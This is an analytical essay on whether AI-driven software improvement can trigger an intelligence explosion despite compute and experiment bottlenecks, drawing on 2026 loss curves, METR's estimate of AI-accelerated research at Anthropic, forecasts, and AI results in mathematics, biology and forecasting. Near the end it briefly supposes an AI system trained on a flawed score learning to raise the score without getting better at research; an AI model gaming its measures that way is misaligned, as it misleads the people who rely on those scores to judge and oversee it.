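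A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. The software gains behind these estimates came while computing power was growing quickly, so some of them may have been due to the additional chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing, millions of machine researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

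Eth and Davidson reply that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A huge workforce could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it, and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

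Training time is another obstacle, because pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, can take months. But researchers who made training 30 times as efficient could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If each run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Laboratories might also be able to skip pretraining for a while. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later stages of training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

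*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research. It estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, from how laboratories responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest one input can readily replace the other, whereas if they hardly changed the mix, they probably need both.

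The data consist of just 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this estimate, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and the loop accelerates if *r* is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other model counts the experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its leading AI systems, instead of raw computing power. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two models' estimates differ because the leading AI systems grew so quickly. Each unit of computation became cheaper, but a near-full-size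 experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages.

If the second model is right, being able to train GPT-3 on a laptop wouldn't help much. The discovery that made this possible would also let the laboratory train a more advanced model on its main chips, but the laboratory could run no more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used in training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. If the baseline model were correct, controlling for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed enormously.

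Premise C assumes that results rise in proportion to computing speed. In the software loop the chips stay the same, so the corresponding assumption is that results rise in proportion to the amount of thinking done on them. In the intermediate case where σ is 1, if thinking and computing power matter equally, doubling the thinking increases research effort by only 41%. Premise C is then false by a wide margin, but the loop still accelerates if *r* is above 2. Eth and Davidson's correction for fixed hardware has the same effect because it halves *r*.

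A training run in this loop consists entirely of arithmetic, which is formal symbol manipulation. But a system that thinks faster still has to wait for the chips to finish the run.

More recent models leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, more research per chip and the automation of tasks that only people could do before. Its model leaves out the limits that experiments and training might impose. Cunningham and colleagues include both limits, and add that a shortage of data could also weaken the loop of self-improvement.

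### Discoveries that need scale

Some algorithmic discoveries are valuable mainly to people who can get more chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. A model trained on the newest data needed a twelfth as much computing power to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests, while one with the newest design needed a little over a quarter as much.

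Much of the research on model design dealt with problems that appear as models grow, such as training that becomes unstable or runs out of memory. Solving these problems let laboratories use far more computing power, so Patel and Han don't conclude that the research achieved little. This benefit largely doesn't appear in small experiments, and it would be less useful to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

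The two gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. Eth and Davidson cite a faster doubling for language models, every eight months, which would make sense if some improvements help more at larger scales. However, the comparison is weak evidence for this because the two figures cover different periods and measure different things.

Improving data may be easier to automate, since machine researchers could train models on different selections and compare the results. Patel and Han caution that careful selection might matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor data as well as good. They also don't know how far artificially generated text can make up for the limited supply of human writing.

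### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the kind of figures that laboratories rarely share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for tracking AI progress by how well models predict text they haven't seen. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations at each step, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

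According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki thought a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself was conceivable as soon as 2027.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the new rate.

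Something other than AI may have caused the fall in pretraining loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of human research at once, using the computing power that had built up. This would also explain the long flat stretch before the fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Whatever the explanation, OpenAI's stock of chips was growing rapidly, so the curve doesn't show what better software could achieve on fixed hardware.

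Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki with his own company's loss curve. He writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated. Yet he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if laboratories need chips largely to discover better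 algorithms rather than to make the final training run ever larger. Kaplan's account therefore supports Eth and Davidson on the importance of software and their critics on the importance of experiments.

The most direct evidence on the self-improvement loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. A year earlier,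 Whitfill and Wu's example of AI improving AI was AlphaEvolve, which cut the training time of language models by 1%.

The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its private indicators.

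A pseudonymous LessWrong writer proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited AI assistants with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suspects that the same improvement reached Anthropic later. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and the acceleration it attributes to AI is mainly the current one.

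If METR is right about the cause, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero is hard to believe. With σ at zero, extra thinking would have achieved nothing unless Anthropic's capacity for large experiments had also grown. That capacity may have grown, since the leading laboratories were acquiring chips quickly, so the measurement doesn't establish how a laboratory would fare without new chips.

### Forecasts of 2027 and 2040

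The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, gave METR's assessment more weight than any other evidence when it revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

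Several of the forecasting methods assume no further acceleration from AI. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, AI will replace human researchers by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. A more detailed model that includes feedback, fitted to the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

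The forecast therefore depends heavily on recent trends, and not entirely on the software loop. The forecasters' own models gave the observation very little chance, so AI may be advancing faster than they thought, or the observation may be wrong. If nostalgebraist's explanation is correct, there was much less reason for the revision.

Ege Erdil, who has also studied returns to research, expects full automation later, and gave a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Whitfill and Wu report that a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues found that returns to software research might be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was mixed. In essays for Epoch AI in 2025, Erdil argued that progress in algorithms depends on growing computing power for experiments, and that automating the whole economy requires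 many abilities besides those used in AI research.

The years 2027 and 2040 refer to different events, so comparing them overstates the disagreement. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's closest estimate is a 35–65% chance of AI with similar ability before 2028. Both therefore take an early explosion seriously without treating it as certain.

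Neither forecast requires premise C to be strictly true. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress increases less than proportionally with the work done. In the example where thinking and computing power matter equally and σ is 1, a 1.7-fold increase in research effort takes about 2.9 times as much thinking. The loop can continue despite a constant shortfall of that kind if research returns are high enough. If σ is below 1, the shortfall grows as machine researchers multiply faster than the chips for their experiments.

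## What mathematics and laboratory science show

If computers are good at formal symbol manipulation and little else, AI should advance faster in subjects that consist entirely of symbols than in subjects where researchers have to find things out about the world. The results of 2026 allow a rough test, because AI made major contributions to both kinds of subject within a few months.

### Proofs, an algorithm and a broken signature scheme

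The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It specifies where the zeta function equals zero, and the positions of these zeros limit how far the count of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a computer can check whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. This checking is as formal as the clerk's sums, since a program can do it without understanding what a prime number is.

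The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines. Volunteers confirmed it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One checking program checked it all in under 28 minutes, or about 10,000 lines a second (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On the day of the announcement, Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that people would still have to make sure Lean had checked the right theorem. This was unusually easy because Lean's shared library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted.

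The timeline in Alpöge's announcement covers about six weeks, from a related result by OpenAI on 6 October to a proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. In passages quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he chose to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and found the right setting in which to try them on the real one. He writes that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

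Few people expected this. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the hypothesis that still raised the known minimum share of zeros obeying it from 41.6% to 67.2%. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but until October 2026 nobody had proved that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof, which it had given to five outside experts, who withheld it during their review. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but that it is hard to tell whether it proves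 the theorem announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and they accepted it in November. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis is that every method takes time that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case, even if some are much faster than trying every combination.

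Anthropic had its own refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. The company published it eleven days later, with a Lean proof, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A label on the paper rates human understanding of it as "some parts", but Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

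The discovery will not make any computer faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. A machine can therefore make a historic discovery in the theory of computation without speeding up the next hardware doubling.

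The attack on HAWK had more immediate consequences. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Key strength is measured in bits, so halving it from 128 to 64, for example, cuts the work of an attack from about 2^128 steps to 2^64. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

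The human contribution varied widely among these results. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, while Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm by itself. None of the four discoveries required measurements, and all of them support premise B, that computers can do the intellectual work of research, at least for formal subjects.

### Waiting for the laboratory

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

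That rate is useful to a biologist who can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90). But the laboratory still had to make and test the proteins to learn which ones worked, and a protein that binds to its target needs much more work before it can become a medicine.

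Anthropic's biologists had a faster start because the DNA data they needed was already on computers. In September, the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the new system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Searching a database can show that a stretch of DNA looks like a known system, but finding out what it does usually takes experiments.

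The human contribution to that discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but he thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

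Analysing existing data can be even quicker. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents analysed experimental data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents compared the effects of disrupting various genes with the scientific literature and suggested biological mechanisms that might explain those effects. Scientists then had to test the suggestions.

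Drug trials take longest. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before approval. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well. Faster thinking might help plan the trial, but doctors would still have to follow the patients long enough to see whether their lungs got worse.

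A survey suggests that the same thing is happening on a smaller scale in many laboratories. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

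A growing backlog doesn't mean that science has slowed down. If a laboratory used to produce ten hypotheses a month and test all ten, and now produces fifteen and tests twelve, its backlog grows by three a month even though it tests more. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions. Still, a growing backlog is what the objection from pace predicts, and other figures fit that prediction. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68% of them had used it to develop research ideas, the stage that fills the backlog.

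Even so, the contrast between mathematics and medicine is less stark than the dates suggest, because they mark different achievements. Finding a weakness in HAWK took 60 hours, while rentosertib still needs years of work to show that a drug already found is safe and effective. It is fairer to compare stages of a single project. The enzyme search took less than a day, but weeks later nobody knew the enzyme's function.

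### A formal subject or a quick check?

The critics' prediction has been fairly accurate so far, but the formality of mathematics may not be the reason. A program can also check mathematical answers quickly and reliably, so an AI system can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, as AlphaProof did with the proofs it generated for itself. A laboratory scientist may wait weeks for one result, which may be ambiguous. If quick checking is the reason, AI should also advance fast in subjects about the physical world where somebody has already collected the answers.

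Hurricane forecasting is such a subject, because a storm is not a formal system and a forecaster needs to know the state of the atmosphere. Yet a model that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026 makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, the model had also predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, but had predicted storm strength only about as well.

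Developers could make such progress because meteorologists had spent decades recording the weather. They can train a model on an old storm by having it predict the storm's path from the first few days of data. The computer can immediately compare the prediction with the recorded path, so nobody has to wait for a new storm. This would not work for a new material, which has no past records. Part of a single hurricane season is also a small sample for judging a model's forecasts.

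Mathematics also provides evidence in the opposite direction, because some mathematical work can't be checked quickly. No program can determine whether an explanation is clear. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of his proof that people could read, and that it reached more than 250,000 pages before he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The subject was just as formal in this version, but the explanation lagged far behind the part of the work that a computer could check.

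This isn't true of every AI proof. In early October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared on 19 October. Alpöge also expects mathematicians to simplify his proof greatly. OpenAI seems to see the same gap, since its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to help turn them into understanding.

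The table compares several of these tasks. The last column gives the approximate wait for a verdict, excluding the work before it.

| Task | Formal subject? | How to check an answer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Run a proof checker | Minutes to a day |
| Stating the Yang–Mills theorem correctly | Yes | Have experts examine it | Weeks |
| Predicting the path of a past hurricane | No | Compare with the record | Almost none |
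| Designing a protein that binds | No | Make it and test it | Days or weeks |
| Finding a drug that helps patients | No | Run clinical trials | Years |

The waits correlate more closely with how results are checked than with how formal the subject is. But the table can't show whether checking or formality made AI progress so fast, because the tasks also differ in difficulty, funding and how much human work AI could build on.

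To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a formal task that lacks a quick check with a physical task that has one. They might train one copy of a model to prove theorems using only written proofs as examples, with no program to correct its attempts. They could train a second copy to predict the properties of physical samples, with an automated instrument measuring each sample within seconds. Both copies would start with the same abilities and get the same computing power for practice. The researchers would then test the first copy with a proof checker and the second on new samples, and score each by the share of human specialists it outperforms.

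If the first copy improved more, that would support the view that AI is best at formal work because the work is formal. If the second improved more, quick checks would be the better explanation. Repeating the experiment with a proof checker for the first copy and no instrument for the second would show how much each gained from correction.

The difference matters for the hardware-doubling argument because people can change how quickly they get answers in a subject. They can't turn a hurricane into a formal system, but they can record thousands of storms, and a chip maker could build instruments that measure a wafer sooner. If the lack of a formal system were the limit, none of this would help much. The objection from pace applies under either explanation, since some checks take months however good the instruments are.

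### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the progress in mathematics is a preview of what is coming in AI research. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

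The Riemann proof gave people who share this view a further argument. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This is his reply to the suspicion, reasonable until then, that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI.

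Much of AI research does look testable. A developer who rewrites a program to run faster can time both versions. A new training method should lower pretraining loss, which a computer can calculate. Nobody has to grow cells or wait for patients. Pachocki, at OpenAI, has also raised the possibility that pretraining will follow mathematics.

Testing a training method takes far more time and computing power than checking a proof. A program checked 17 million lines of mathematics in less than half an hour, whereas a full-scale training run can take months and occupies chips that other experiments need. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, a problem that doesn't arise with a theorem proved for all numbers.

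The scores in AI research are also less trustworthy. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. No measure of AI ability has such a guarantee. Kaplan, at Anthropic, argues that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An AI system trained on a flawed score might learn to raise it without getting better at research. Even in mathematics, the Yang–Mills experts had to strengthen the formal theorem before a valid proof of it established what OpenAI had announced.

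These differences are reasons to expect slower and less even progress than in mathematics, but they don't rule progress out. AI should improve fastest at jobs such as speeding up code, where a test takes seconds, and more slowly at finding training methods that help only in the largest models. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that some of the success in mathematics is carrying over.

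Patel's forecast about experts in every field stretches the comparison with mathematics further, because in many fields even the best experts have to wait for results from the physical world. But the forecast is about ability, and an AI system could match an expert without speeding up the expert's field. It could become the world's best lung specialist in 2028, for example, and still have to wait for the trial to find out whether rentosertib works.
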